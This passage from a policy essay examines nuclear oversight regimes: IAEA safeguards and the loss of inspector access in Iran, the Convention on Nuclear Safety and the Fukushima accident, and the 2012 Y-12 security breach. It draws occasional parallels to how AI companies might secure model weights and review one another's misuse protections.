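Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards under INFCIRC/153. Inspectors regularly visited its main declared site at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. In November 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, they checked the research reactor fuel there and found it all present. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave the IAEA the right to search anywhere in the country. Its teams found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, mainly with electromagnetic separators, which sort uranium atoms by mass. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that Iraq had not declared and the inspectors had not entered.

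The accounting had worked for the declared fuel, which was where Iraq said it was. Inspectors had checked whether the declaration was correct but had done little to check whether it was complete. INFCIRC/153 covered all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, including any the state had hidden, and it allowed special inspections if the ordinary information was inadequate. But an inspector who follows an agreed list of measuring points is unlikely to learn about a building that isn't on the list. A more accurate material balance at the research reactors would not have revealed such a building.

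The Board answered in 1997 with the model Additional Protocol, a second agreement that a state can sign on top of its safeguards agreement. An IAEA brochure on strengthened safeguards states the new aim, which is credible assurance about the absence of undeclared material and activities as well as about declared material. The protocol widens both what the state must declare and where the inspectors may go:

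- The state has to describe uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts.
- Inspectors can ask to visit these places to check for undeclared activity, usually with 24 hours' notice. If they are already on a nuclear site, two hours or less may be enough for another building there.
- They can wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory. Enrichment leaves microscopic particles behind, and the mix of uranium isotopes in one particle can show how far somebody enriched the material.

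The state may restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, information useful to bomb-makers, or its physical protection arrangements, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question another way. Adopting an additional protocol is voluntary, and more than 140 states have brought one into force. Where a state has only the older safeguards agreement, the IAEA concludes that its declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. The IAEA draws the broader conclusion that all of a state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use only if the state has a protocol in force and the agency has looked for undeclared activities and found no sign of them.

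### What the IAEA can and cannot verify in Iran

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol voluntarily for two periods, the second of which ended in February 2021. Since then inspectors have had no access to the workshops that make its centrifuges, though they still visited the declared plants and knew a good deal about the uranium there. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), dated 4 June, puts Iran's stock on 13 June 2025 at 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium. This included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. If all 440.9 kg were at 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Uranium at 60 per cent needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade, which is around 90 per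 cent.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, because Iran had for years failed to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States attacked three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspections when the attacks started and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. In early July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, although the agency maintains that a state cannot suspend a safeguards agreement.

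The two sides agreed in Cairo that September on procedures for the inspectors' return. By November, inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites but not at the bombed ones, Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board (IAEA, 2025). Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement on 20 November, after another Board resolution. American and Israeli forces attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped a second time.

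Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location, but the June 2026 report shows that inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station in the previous three months or so. Iran had sent no information about the nuclear material anywhere else. Seven of the facilities closed to inspectors contained nuclear material when they were bombed in June 2025. War damage can't explain the whole loss of access, because the attacks left thirteen facilities untouched and inspectors could visit only the three Bushehr units among them.

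The Agency cannot determine the size, composition or location of Iran's uranium stock, or whether Iran is still enriching. It has an opening stock for the balance equation but no closing stock, so it cannot calculate how much uranium is unaccounted for. Satellite pictures show regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran kept some of its most enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles carried. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent remains at one site. This may well be right, but no inspector has been able to check it.

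No inspector has ever seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. The IAEA had planned to visit it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to a confidential document described in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

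In that document, which Grossi sent to member states on 13 November, the Agency formally concluded that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* adds that the location of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium is also unknown. The IAEA has not found that Iran diverted anything. But its goal for unirradiated highly enriched uranium is to detect a diversion within one month, and by November it had not seen the stock for seventeen months.

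### An alarm without a response

The Board took almost fifteen months after its finding of June 2025 to make a referral, which needed a separate resolution. On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) notes that the Board's previous referral, in 2006, led to binding demands and then a series of sanctions. It describes a repeat as unlikely, because Russia and China reject the legal basis of the referral and each can veto any action. Early detection is a weaker deterrent if a state expects no consequences.

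Iran argues that normal inspections are impossible while the United States threatens to bomb its facilities again. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA has also called safe access to the damaged sites "materially impossible". Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied at the Board's November meeting that, by Grossi's own account, no technical obstacle remains. Iran's claim of impossibility is hard to accept for the undamaged laboratories in Tehran, though its fear of another attack is a separate objection.

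Iran's complaint about secrecy deserves more attention, because a complete declaration tells inspectors where a country keeps its most valuable material, and a hostile air force could use the same information. The Business Times notes that military action has twice followed IAEA findings on Iran, though this does not show that anyone used inspectors' information to choose targets. The US State Department has since offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran warned that the reward could tempt inspectors to spy for the United States. Grossi wrote back that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information. He has also proposed resuming inspections gradually rather than all at once, and Iran has not ruled out all cooperation. However, Bushehr was again the only site inspectors visited in the quarter before the November meeting.

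## The Convention on Nuclear Safety: preventing accidents in operation

The inspectors who still visited Iran's Bushehr power station in 2026 went there to account for its uranium, not to check whether the reactor was safe to run. Nuclear safety differs from safeguards and physical protection because accidents can happen without an adversary, as when a pipe cracks or an operator misreads a dial. Earthquakes are not aimed at a plant's weakest wall, so engineers can at least try to estimate how often one will strike. Sharing information is also less risky than in physical protection. If a valve sticks in France, an operator in Korea with the same valve needs to know, and reporting the fault does not help anyone cause it elsewhere.

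### Chernobyl and the first conventions

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, lost control of the chain reaction in one reactor. The plant had no containment vessel, the strong outer shell that holds in radioactive material if a reactor fails, so a very large amount escaped. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until two days later, after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. More than 300,000 people had to leave contaminated areas, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*.

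That September, governments adopted two conventions that apply after an accident. One requires a state to notify others quickly if fallout may cross its borders, and the other covers emergency assistance. Binding duties to prevent accidents came in 1994 with the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which Bloomberg also describes as a response to Chernobyl.

### What the Convention asks of states

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on Nuclear Safety Text*, covers land-based civil nuclear power plants and the storage facilities on the same site that serve them. It does not cover research reactors or military plants, and would not cover the plutonium store in the earlier example unless the store belonged to a power plant.

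Each state must license its plants and have a regulator with enough authority, money and skilled staff to inspect them and withdraw licences. As in physical protection, the regulator must be separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy, and the operator has prime responsibility. The other main duties follow the life of a plant:

- **Siting.** The state has to evaluate what the site could do to the plant, for example through floods, and what the plant could do to the people around it. It must consult neighbouring countries that an accident would probably affect.
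- **Design.** The plant needs several levels of protection against a release, and its technology must have support from experience, testing or analysis.
- **Operation.** The operator must stay within limits derived from the safety analysis, follow approved procedures, prepare for accidents and report significant incidents to the regulator.

A state must urgently make all "reasonably practicable" improvements to plants that were already running when it joined the Convention. It should plan to close any plant that it cannot bring up to standard, though it may consider energy supply and economic cost when setting the date.

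The Convention's obligations are general principles, largely drawn from a 1993 IAEA publication (IAEA, 2024). The details are in the IAEA's safety standards, which do not bind states.

The parties meet at least every three years to review one another's national reports, in which each describes how it has carried out its duties. They question each other about the reports in confidential debates and publish a summary. No foreign inspector checks the reports against conditions at the plants, and the treaty has no sanctions. If two states disagree about what the treaty requires, they consult each other at a meeting of the parties.

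### How an operator earns a licence

A regulator usually expects the operator to show that its own plant is safe enough to run. The operator does this with a safety case, a documented argument backed by evidence. Many countries call the main document a safety analysis report. The safety case lists what could go wrong, such as a broken pipe or the loss of electricity from the grid, and has to show that in each event the plant could still control the chain reaction, remove heat from the fuel and confine radioactive material. The regulator's specialists look for missing events and overly optimistic assumptions. Tests then have to show that the finished plant matches the design, and the operator must update the analysis as it learns more.

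Removing heat takes the longest. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive products in the fuel keep decaying and producing heat, which operators cannot stop. Just after shutdown, this heat is about 6 per cent of the reactor's full heat output, or roughly 140 megawatts in a reactor that produces 2,400 megawatts of heat. The fuel can therefore melt hours after a successful shutdown if the cooling fails.

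Designers respond with defence in depth, a series of protections in which each level is there in case the one before it fails.

| Level | Aim | Typical means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults in normal operation | Cautious design, good construction, maintenance |
| 2 | Catch a fault before it becomes an accident | Monitoring and automatic controls |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers foresaw | Emergency cooling, backup generators |
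| 4 | Limit a severe accident that they did not foresee | Improvised cooling, protection of the containment |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a release | Emergency centres, sheltering, evacuation |

The levels multiply protection only if they fail independently. Suppose a plant loses grid power once in ten years, and each of its two backup supplies fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all power once in 100,000 years. Now suppose both backups are in the same basement, and a flood that comes once in 1,000 years cuts the grid and disables them both. The plant then loses all power about once in 1,000 years, roughly a hundred times as often. A third backup in that basement would hardly help.

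Many regulators also set numerical targets. An advisory group to the IAEA proposed that severe damage to a reactor's core should happen less often than about once in 10,000 years of operation at an existing plant, and once in 100,000 at a new one. Bloomberg cited a world total of 438 reactors in 2015. If each just met the target for existing plants, one would suffer severe core damage about every 23 years.

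By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 14,500 years, so the target implied one or two such accidents. Three had happened at large power plants, at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, at Chernobyl and at Fukushima. This is weak evidence that reactors were missing the target, since even if they were meeting it, three or more accidents would happen by chance about one time in six. But the three accidents wrecked five cores, because a single tsunami disabled three reactors at Fukushima. A calculation that treats each reactor separately leaves out the possibility that one event will disable several.

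An AI developer could not easily borrow this kind of target for misuse, because customers, unlike waves, adapt to the defences they meet.

Estimates of how often equipment fails depend on incident reports. Under the Convention, operators must report significant incidents to their regulator, and states must ensure that the incidents are analysed, the conclusions acted on and important lessons shared abroad. Regulators exchange accounts of incidents through a reporting system run by the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. Operators do the same through the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which they founded in 1989 in response to Chernobyl. Both systems restrict most of their reports to members, so mainly professionals see them.

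### The flood at Fukushima Daiichi

A magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the Japanese coast on 11 March 2011. Three of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), were running, and they shut down automatically. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site to about 14 metres above sea level, while the reactor buildings stood at about 10 metres.

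The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* traces what followed through the levels of defence. The flood overcame the first three levels at once by disabling the backup power and the seawater pumps that carried heat away. The operators then had to improvise at level 4 with hardly any working instruments. They quickly prepared low-pressure pumps to get water into Unit 1, but the pressure inside the reactor was too high, and the valves that could have lowered it needed power. Unit 1's core was damaged within about five hours. At Unit 2, a steam-driven pump designed to run for at least four hours ran for about 68 hours without electrical control before it failed and the fuel melted. The fuel in Unit 3 also melted. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel blew up three reactor buildings, and about 150,000 people left their homes.

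The wave was far larger than the plant's design allowed for, but TEPCO had already calculated one of similar size. Business Standard, which described the IAEA's findings before their official release, reported that analyses between 2007 and 2009 had considered a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima and a tsunami of around 15 metres. TEPCO and its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), decided they needed further studies, and TEPCO took no extra precautions in the meantime.

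TEPCO could fairly say that these trial calculations went beyond the method Japanese engineers had agreed on, and that Japanese scientists did not think a magnitude 9 earthquake credible there. But the trial calculation produced the wave without assuming a magnitude 9 earthquake, and TEPCO could have put some backup equipment on higher ground or in watertight rooms before the science was settled.

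Japan's parliament, the National Diet, set up its own inquiry, which was much harsher. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) called the accident "manmade". The commissioners found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. NISA had nevertheless told operators that they need not plan for a total loss of power, and had then asked them to write the justification. The commissioners also thought that an American security order might have prevented the accident if NISA had passed it on to TEPCO. They suspected that the earthquake itself had damaged Unit 1, but the IAEA reported three years later that it had found no sign of earthquake damage to the main safety features.

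Incident reporting failed even though floods had occurred at several nuclear plants before the Fukushima Daiichi accident. A storm flooded two reactors at Le Blayais in France in 1999, the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded seawater pumps at a plant in Madras in 2004, and an earthquake in 2007 broke a pipe that flooded part of another TEPCO plant. The IAEA found that Japanese regulations had not adequately considered such incidents.

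Japan was a party to the Convention, so other countries had been reviewing its reports for years. They probably missed the tsunami risk because each state writes its own report. The National Diet of Japan found that NISA published nothing about its instructions to TEPCO on tsunami defences and kept no records of them, so foreign reviewers could not have known about the instructions or the calculation.

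Other weaknesses were easier to see. Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, although the Convention calls for regulation and promotion to be separate. Japanese regulations also did not require operators to reassess natural hazards regularly. Reviewers could comment on these weaknesses, but Japan did not have to fix them. AI companies that reviewed one another's misuse protections from written reports would also be unable to assess any test result that a company left out.

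### An amendment and a declaration

In December 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required plants to be capable of avoiding releases that contaminate land beyond the site for a long time if an accident happened. It would have applied the same objective to existing plants to identify and carry out suitable improvements. At the 2014 review meeting, two-thirds of the parties voting agreed to hold a conference on the amendment.

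Old reactors were the main difficulty. More than half of the world's reactors were at least 30 years old, and Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, told Bloomberg that many countries feared massive costs from upgrading them. The United States and Russia opposed the amendment. Edwin Lyman, an American nuclear safety specialist quoted by Swissinfo, said that cheap natural gas had already put American plants under great pressure and that there were worries about the cost of further upgrades.

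The opponents also raised the problem of compliance. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2015) told the conference that all participants would consistently carry out a measure only if they had agreed to it by consensus. This argument has some force. ENSI, the Swiss regulator, acknowledged that the opponents could have declined to ratify stricter terms, and that many of the willing countries had no reactors or already had such rules. About twenty-five states have likewise stayed outside the Amendment on physical protection. But consensus lets any country with old reactors block rules that would cost it money.

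Rafael Grossi, now the IAEA's Director General, presided over the conference, which met on 9 February 2015. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) records that the parties could not reach consensus on the amendment and unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. Under the Declaration, designers of new plants should aim to prevent accidents and to avoid releases large enough to require long-term protective measures. Existing plants should have regular safety assessments and timely improvements where "reasonably practicable or achievable". National rules should take the IAEA's standards into account.

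The Declaration is not binding, and its principles guide the parties only "as appropriate". For old reactors, it adds little to the 1994 Convention's requirement of "reasonably practicable" improvements. Construction at Fukushima Daiichi began in 1967, so a plant like it would come under the weaker provision for existing plants. The Declaration did change the review, because the parties agreed that national reports should cover its principles and describe planned improvements to existing plants.

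### Shared standards, national enforcement

The parties put a lot of work into the tenth review meeting, in April 2026. According to their *Summary Report* (2026), they submitted 5,481 written questions and answered all but 79. Thirteen of the 98 parties filed no national report, but none of them has a nuclear power plant. Bangladesh, which is building its first plant, did not answer the questions it received. Iran, which operates Bushehr, is not a party to the Convention.

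The reviewers identified 164 challenges and made 57 suggestions, but different groups of countries used different methods to judge, so a state's result may depend partly on its group. Only twelve parties had published their reports on the IAEA's website by the meeting. The other reports were due to appear there 90 days later unless the state objected.

The process does spread knowledge. At the 2014 meeting, parties reported that they had added equipment to cope with long power losses and had reassessed natural hazards. But it was national governments and regulators that ordered these changes. Japan set up a new regulator in September 2012, and its rules, in force from 2013, required operators to reassess earthquake and tsunami hazards. If Japan had kept its old regulator, NISA, and the old rules, the other parties could only have asked about them again at the next meeting.

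National enforcement also depends on the state controlling its plants. Ukraine told the 2026 meeting that it could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of its Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in an armed conflict. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) says that Russia's presence at the plant was preventing the Ukrainian authorities from regulating it effectively. Some parties disputed how the meeting described the plant, and the president attached their statements to his report.

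## Where the nuclear regimes meet: the Y-12 break-in and other conflicts

At Zaporizhzhia, an armed occupation stopped a safety regulator from doing its job. The nuclear regimes usually obstruct one another in more ordinary ways, such as a locked door or a document that too few people may read. Specialists use the term "interface" for a point where two regimes act on the same building, people or information. Responsibilities can also be split within a single regime, as they were in 2012 at Y-12, an American site that stores uranium for weapons.

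### Three fences and a hammer

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security in the 2012 financial year and had a long-standing reputation as one of the most secure sites in the country. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) describes how three people nevertheless reached the wall of its store of highly enriched uranium. Oak Ridge Today (2012) named them as Greg Boertje-Obed, Megan Rice and Michael Walli. They were peace activists, and Rice was an 82-year-old nun.

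Early on 28 July they cut through three fences around the store. Several alarms alerted the guard force immediately, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. An officer inside the building, next to the point of entry, checked the area with a camera that could turn and zoom. Site procedures allowed this only if the camera was locked in position, because an intruder can watch where a moving camera points and stay out of its view. The camera showed the trespassers coming through the fences, but the officer did not notice them on the screen. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking outside.

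The activists defaced the building and beat on its outer wall with a hammer. Officers mistook them for maintenance workers, and later said that such workers often turned up in the dark without warning. The plant superintendent's office confirmed that roofers and repair crews worked early in the morning, but said the guards' employer was involved in approving such work. The investigators could not reconcile the two accounts.

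An officer eventually drove up but did not notice the activists until they walked over to his vehicle and surrendered. He stayed in the vehicle briefly to answer a phone call from a supervisor, then got out without drawing his weapon and let the three wander about and take things from their backpacks. A lieutenant locked down the protected area only after a supervisor had arrived and secured the scene.

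In the eleven-minute theft described earlier, the guards lose if the alarm comes too late. At Y-12 the alarms came in time, but the officers did not act on them. A review in May 2012 had found that the alarm system was very likely to detect intruders, which may well have been true. But if, to use invented figures, sensors detect 95 per cent of intruders and officers recognise only half of the real alarms, the guards will respond to fewer than half of all break-ins.

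### Broken cameras and missing patrols

A fixed camera covering the spot where the activists got in had been out of service for about six months. A feature of another device, which the Office of Inspector General did not describe, was also broken. If it had worked, the guards would probably have detected the activists as soon as they entered the security zone. Nobody knew how long it had been broken, because testers checked only that the equipment was sending a signal.

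Y-12 rated its cameras "security significant", a grade that allowed repairs to wait. Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas, rated its cameras critical, and the Energy Department required work on critical equipment to begin within 24 hours. Y-12 also used its maintenance staff to install new equipment for an $85 million upgrade, so the backlog of repairs grew.

When a device failed, the site relied on what it called compensatory measures, such as sending an officer to check an area that a camera no longer covered. But Y-12 was cutting back on the officers this required. In December 2011, NNSA had told the site to plan for a smaller security budget, which NNSA headquarters attributed mainly to changes in the site's footprint and better technology. The guard contractor then stopped nightly interior patrols and reduced the number of roving ones. Officials therefore accepted fewer patrols partly because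 of the technology, even though they were tolerating broken equipment because officers could cover for it. Contractors and federal officials received the same daily list of faulty equipment, but none of them assessed how the combined faults affected the security of an area.

Federal officials at the site told the investigators that, under a new system of contractor governance, they could no longer intervene if the contractor had identified the faults and put compensatory measures in place. NNSA based its ratings on quarterly reports that drew on the contractors' self-assessments, and Y-12, one of the best-funded nuclear sites in the world, scored highly.

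### Two contractors

NNSA had hired one company to run the site, including the alarms and cameras and their performance tests, and another, under a separate contract, to supply and train the guards. The Office of Inspector General found that this arrangement "impeded the integrated management" of security and split accountability between the two companies.

The guard contractor had raised many concerns about equipment in the $85 million upgrade and had sometimes recommended a delay. A working group from the guard and operating contractors identified issues it considered significant for security. The operating contractor's project manager decided that many of these did not affect the protection of the site's materials and deferred them. The manager could not say how many had been addressed by the time of the break-in.

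The inspector general criticised the contractual division but did not treat it as the main cause. It was one of several problems, along with poor maintenance, poor training in procedures, tight budgets and weak oversight, and he wrote only that it "appeared to have led to conflicting priorities". It is hard to attribute one officer's decision to silence an alarm without looking out of the window to the division. The division better explains why officers often learned that a camera was broken only when they tried to use it to check an alarm.

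After the break-in, NNSA placed the guard contract under the operating contractor and demanded that the operator explain why it should keep its own contract. The site reclassified its cameras as critical within 24 hours, repaired most of the critical equipment, took steps to reduce false alarms and began adding barriers around the store. The guard contractor cancelled a plan to cut 70 jobs. The inspector general's eight recommendations dealt mostly with repairs, resources and whether federal officials were getting accurate information. None concerned merging the contracts, which NNSA had already done.

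But merging the contracts also removed an independent critic of the equipment. Once the guard contractor worked for the company that ran the equipment, its complaints became an internal matter, and federal officials would have to check the equipment themselves to find out that a camera had failed.

The site's problems continued after the changes. The Office of Inspector General's *Special Report* says that during a later inspection, an inspector found a written security test in a guard official's patrol vehicle the day before officers were due to take it. The report traces the leak partly to an email that asked for comments on the questions without detailed instructions for protecting them. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, an article by the watchdog group POGO, quotes another inspector general's report, which found that the site had spent more than $50 million on upgrades without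 a comprehensive way to integrate its security and access control systems.

The Y-12 break-in is weak evidence for merging the three nuclear regimes, because both contractors worked on physical protection. It gives a much stronger reason not to separate people who depend on each other minute to minute, such as the guard who answers an alarm and the technician who maintains the camera. An AI company could make the same mistake within a single standard for securing model weights, if one team watched for intruders and another maintained the monitoring software without telling the first team what was broken.

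### Doors that keep thieves out and workers in

Physical protection and safety can conflict. Two years before the break-in, the IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), usually called INSAG-24, examined such conflicts. The International Nuclear Safety Group, a panel of experts that advises the IAEA, wrote it with help from the agency's security advisers. The clearest example is a barrier that delays attackers but can also delay firefighters or block an evacuation route. Guards may take up firing positions from which their bullets could hit safety equipment. Heavy armour around a machine makes routine maintenance harder, and electricians who switch off the power for repairs may also switch off the surveillance cameras.

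If a chain reaction starts by accident in a plutonium store, workers have to leave immediately, but the guards would prefer them to leave one at a time through a detector. If the alarm unlocks every door, an employee can set it off and walk out with a can of plutonium under his coat. One workable solution is an exit that opens from the inside, sounds an alarm and leads into a fenced yard well away from the radiation, where guards can count and search people before letting them go. Entry records then help with both security and safety, since they also show whether anyone is still inside.

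Some conflicts have no such solution. INSAG-24 recommends that safety and security specialists then choose whatever minimises the overall risk to the public. To work that out, they need to know how often attacks would happen, and they usually don't. Suppose a new barrier would delay firefighters, and the safety engineers estimate that this would cause one extra release of radiation every 10,000 years. The barrier would also stop half of the attacks that would otherwise cause a similar release. It reduces the overall risk only if such attacks would happen more than once every 5,000 years, and nobody knows whether they would. INSAG-24 notes that security specialists rarely use probabilities because they are difficult to apply to attackers. The two sides therefore have to negotiate, and the result probably depends a good deal on who is in charge.

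### The order that Japan did not pass on

Secrecy can also stop safety lessons from spreading. In February 2002, five months after the 11 September attacks, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a security order to American nuclear power plants. Section B.5.b of the order required them to prepare for losing a large area of the plant to explosions or fire, as might happen if terrorists crashed an airliner into it. Operators had to plan how to cool the fuel and protect the containment with whatever people and equipment were left. Plants acquired portable pumps and wrote instructions for running some cooling equipment by hand without electricity.

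B.5.b was a security measure because of the threat it addressed, but it mostly required ordinary preparation for a severe accident. A portable pump is as useful after a flood as after a plane crash. The NRC still kept the details confidential, because a list of the areas whose loss would most endanger a plant would help an attacker.

Japan's regulator, NISA, never passed this order on to TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi. The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), chartered by Japan's parliament, thought the order might have prevented the accident. This is plausible because batteries and a rehearsed procedure for opening Unit 1's pressure-relief valves might have let the operators use the pumps they had ready.

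It is also hard to prove. Unit 1 lasted only about five hours, so any equipment would have had to be nearby and undamaged by the flood. American plants had planned mainly for the loss of one reactor at a time, while Fukushima lost three. TEPCO had not acted on its own calculation of a large tsunami, so it might not have acted on a foreign order either. The International House of Japan (2026) cites an American industry report that found TEPCO might have coped better if its staff had been more willing to challenge assumptions.

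Secrecy explains only part of Japan's failure to act. In March 2009 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) published regulations similar to the post-2001 orders, including the general duty to prepare for losing a large area of a plant. Anyone in Japan could therefore have read about this duty, though not the sensitive details, two years before the flood. Before 2009, however, confidentiality probably made NISA's silence harder to notice. TEPCO could not ask for a measure it had not heard of, and other governments could not easily raise it when they reviewed Japan's safety reports.

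INSAG-24 describes the underlying disagreement. Safety specialists share information by default, while security specialists share it only with people who need it, and both have to make exceptions. For example, a detailed safety analysis should be protected because it may show terrorists which two failures would together cause a meltdown, and the public needs some general information about security. B.5.b could have been divided in much the same way from the start, by publishing the requirement to obtain pumps and keeping the list of vulnerable areas secret. An AI developer that discovers a way around its misuse protections would have a similar choice between warning other developers and keeping the method from people who would use it.

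### Checking every change twice

The 2009 regulations also addressed conflicts between safety and security. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* (2009; 10 CFR 73.58) requires the operator of a power reactor to assess and manage possible harm to both safety and security before changing the plant or its security arrangements. This covers planned and unplanned changes, including repairs, new procedures, changes in guards' assignments and restrictions on access. An operator that finds a possible conflict must tell the relevant staff and take measures to keep the plant both safe and secure.

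For example, an operator that wants to weld shut a side door that thieves might use must first check whether workers need that door to escape or firefighters need it to get in. It may have to build another exit first. The rule does not require the safety and security departments to merge or give either one priority, but it makes it harder for either to claim afterwards that nobody consulted it. The rule would not have helped at Y-12, because it applies only to civil power reactors, and a check before each change would easily miss a camera that broke and stayed broken.

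In June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed removing 73.58. It argued in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) that the detail belongs in guidance, and proposed a shorter, performance-based duty elsewhere in its regulations. Operators would still have to evaluate and manage changes so as to prevent or mitigate harm to safety or security. The proposal is part of a wider effort to reduce regulatory burdens under an executive order, and the NRC expects the whole package to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. The security proposal was apparently not yet final when the NRC finalised a separate rule on reusing test data, since the NRC called that rule the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

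The existing text lists kinds of change that operators tend to overlook, such as a temporary access restriction, and an inspector can point to the list. The shorter duty might work just as well at a plant with a careful operator, but an AI standard would benefit from a similar list. Before a company limited its employees' access to model weights, it would have to check whether the people who test its misuse protections could still do their work.

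### Designing for all three

Checking changes one at a time works less well when the conflict is part of a facility's physical design. Supporters of "3S" (safety, security and safeguards) therefore want designers to consider all three from the beginning. G8 leaders endorsed a 3S initiative at their 2008 summit in Japan.

The plutonium store shows why the timing matters. Inspectors want to measure 20 of its 100 cans. If the instruments are in another building, guards have to escort each one, engineers have to limit how many travel together, and inspectors have to make sure nobody swaps one on the way. An architect could avoid most of this by putting a measuring station inside the vault, with a fixed place for each can. If the owner adds the station ten years later, builders may have to cut through a wall that shields people from radiation and delays thieves.

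INSAG-24 covers safety and security but not safeguards, the third S. It says that safeguards also need integrating, but that at power plants they do not usually conflict with safety in the same way. Conflicts are more likely at plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, where diversion is a greater concern. The NRC's 2026 proposal comes closer to 3S for Category II material, the middle level of protection. Operators would have to coordinate their security plans with other plans at the site and manage possible harm to safety, security and "material control", which means the operator's control of its own material, not inspection by the IAEA.

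Considering security early in a reactor's design also means that more people see secrets, because the architect cannot plan around the guards' positions without knowing them. American operators may currently store this kind of security information only on standalone computers. (The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls it "safeguards information", although it concerns guards and alarms, not IAEA safeguards.) The Commission acknowledged that the restriction to standalone computers is a significant burden for companies that want to build security into new reactors from the start. It has proposed letting them view the information on networked computers, as long as the systems that store it meet federal security controls. The proposal is reasonable, since a reactor whose designers never saw the security plan is likely to need expensive changes later, but each additional computer is another place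 from which someone could steal the plan.

### How much to merge

The case for integration is strongest during an emergency. If attackers set fire to a plant, somebody has to decide whether firefighters may go in before the police have found the last attacker, and two managers with equal authority could easily delay that decision by disagreeing. INSAG-24 recommends a single chain of command at the operator and joint exercises with the outside forces that would respond. Soldiers or police should consult the operator before acting on the site, except when there is no time, and the operator should write procedures for those situations in advance.

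INSAG-24 is less strict about how regulators are organized. Many countries have one agency for both safety and security, which makes contradictory rules less likely, but two agencies are acceptable if they have a mechanism for consulting each other. European regulators have tried such consultation. In 2017 WENRA, an association of nuclear safety regulators, set up a task force that included security experts. The separate association of security regulators endorsed the task force's report, *Interfaces between nuclear safety and nuclear security*.

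Opponents of a full merger can point out that safety and security need different people and different rules. Security staff often come from the police or the army, and they depend on government intelligence that plant engineers may not see. If one department ran both on a single budget, a manager could cut patrols to pay for pumps without anyone outside noticing. If the department also shared its files, it would have to either let more people read the security plans or apply the strictest confidentiality rule to everything. The second option could keep useful safety advice from people who need it, as happened with B.5.b, where the advice stayed confidential because it was part of a security order.

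The IAEA has kept to coordinating safety and security. Anita Nilsson, the former head of the agency's nuclear security office, said in World Nuclear News' *INSAG highlights links between safety and security* that INSAG-24's insights "remain valid" although much had changed since 2010. The agency's safety and security advisers published their first joint report in 2023. The IAEA then published *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces Between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2024), which compiles guidance for regulators.

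Safeguards inspectors have to stay outside any merged organisation. They and the guards can rely on the same building design and sometimes the same cameras, and the inspectors' seals may help to reveal a theft. But a camera is of little use to inspectors if the government they are checking can edit the recording, so the IAEA has to control its own equipment, even where a second camera on the same wall seems wasteful.

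## RAND's security levels for model weights

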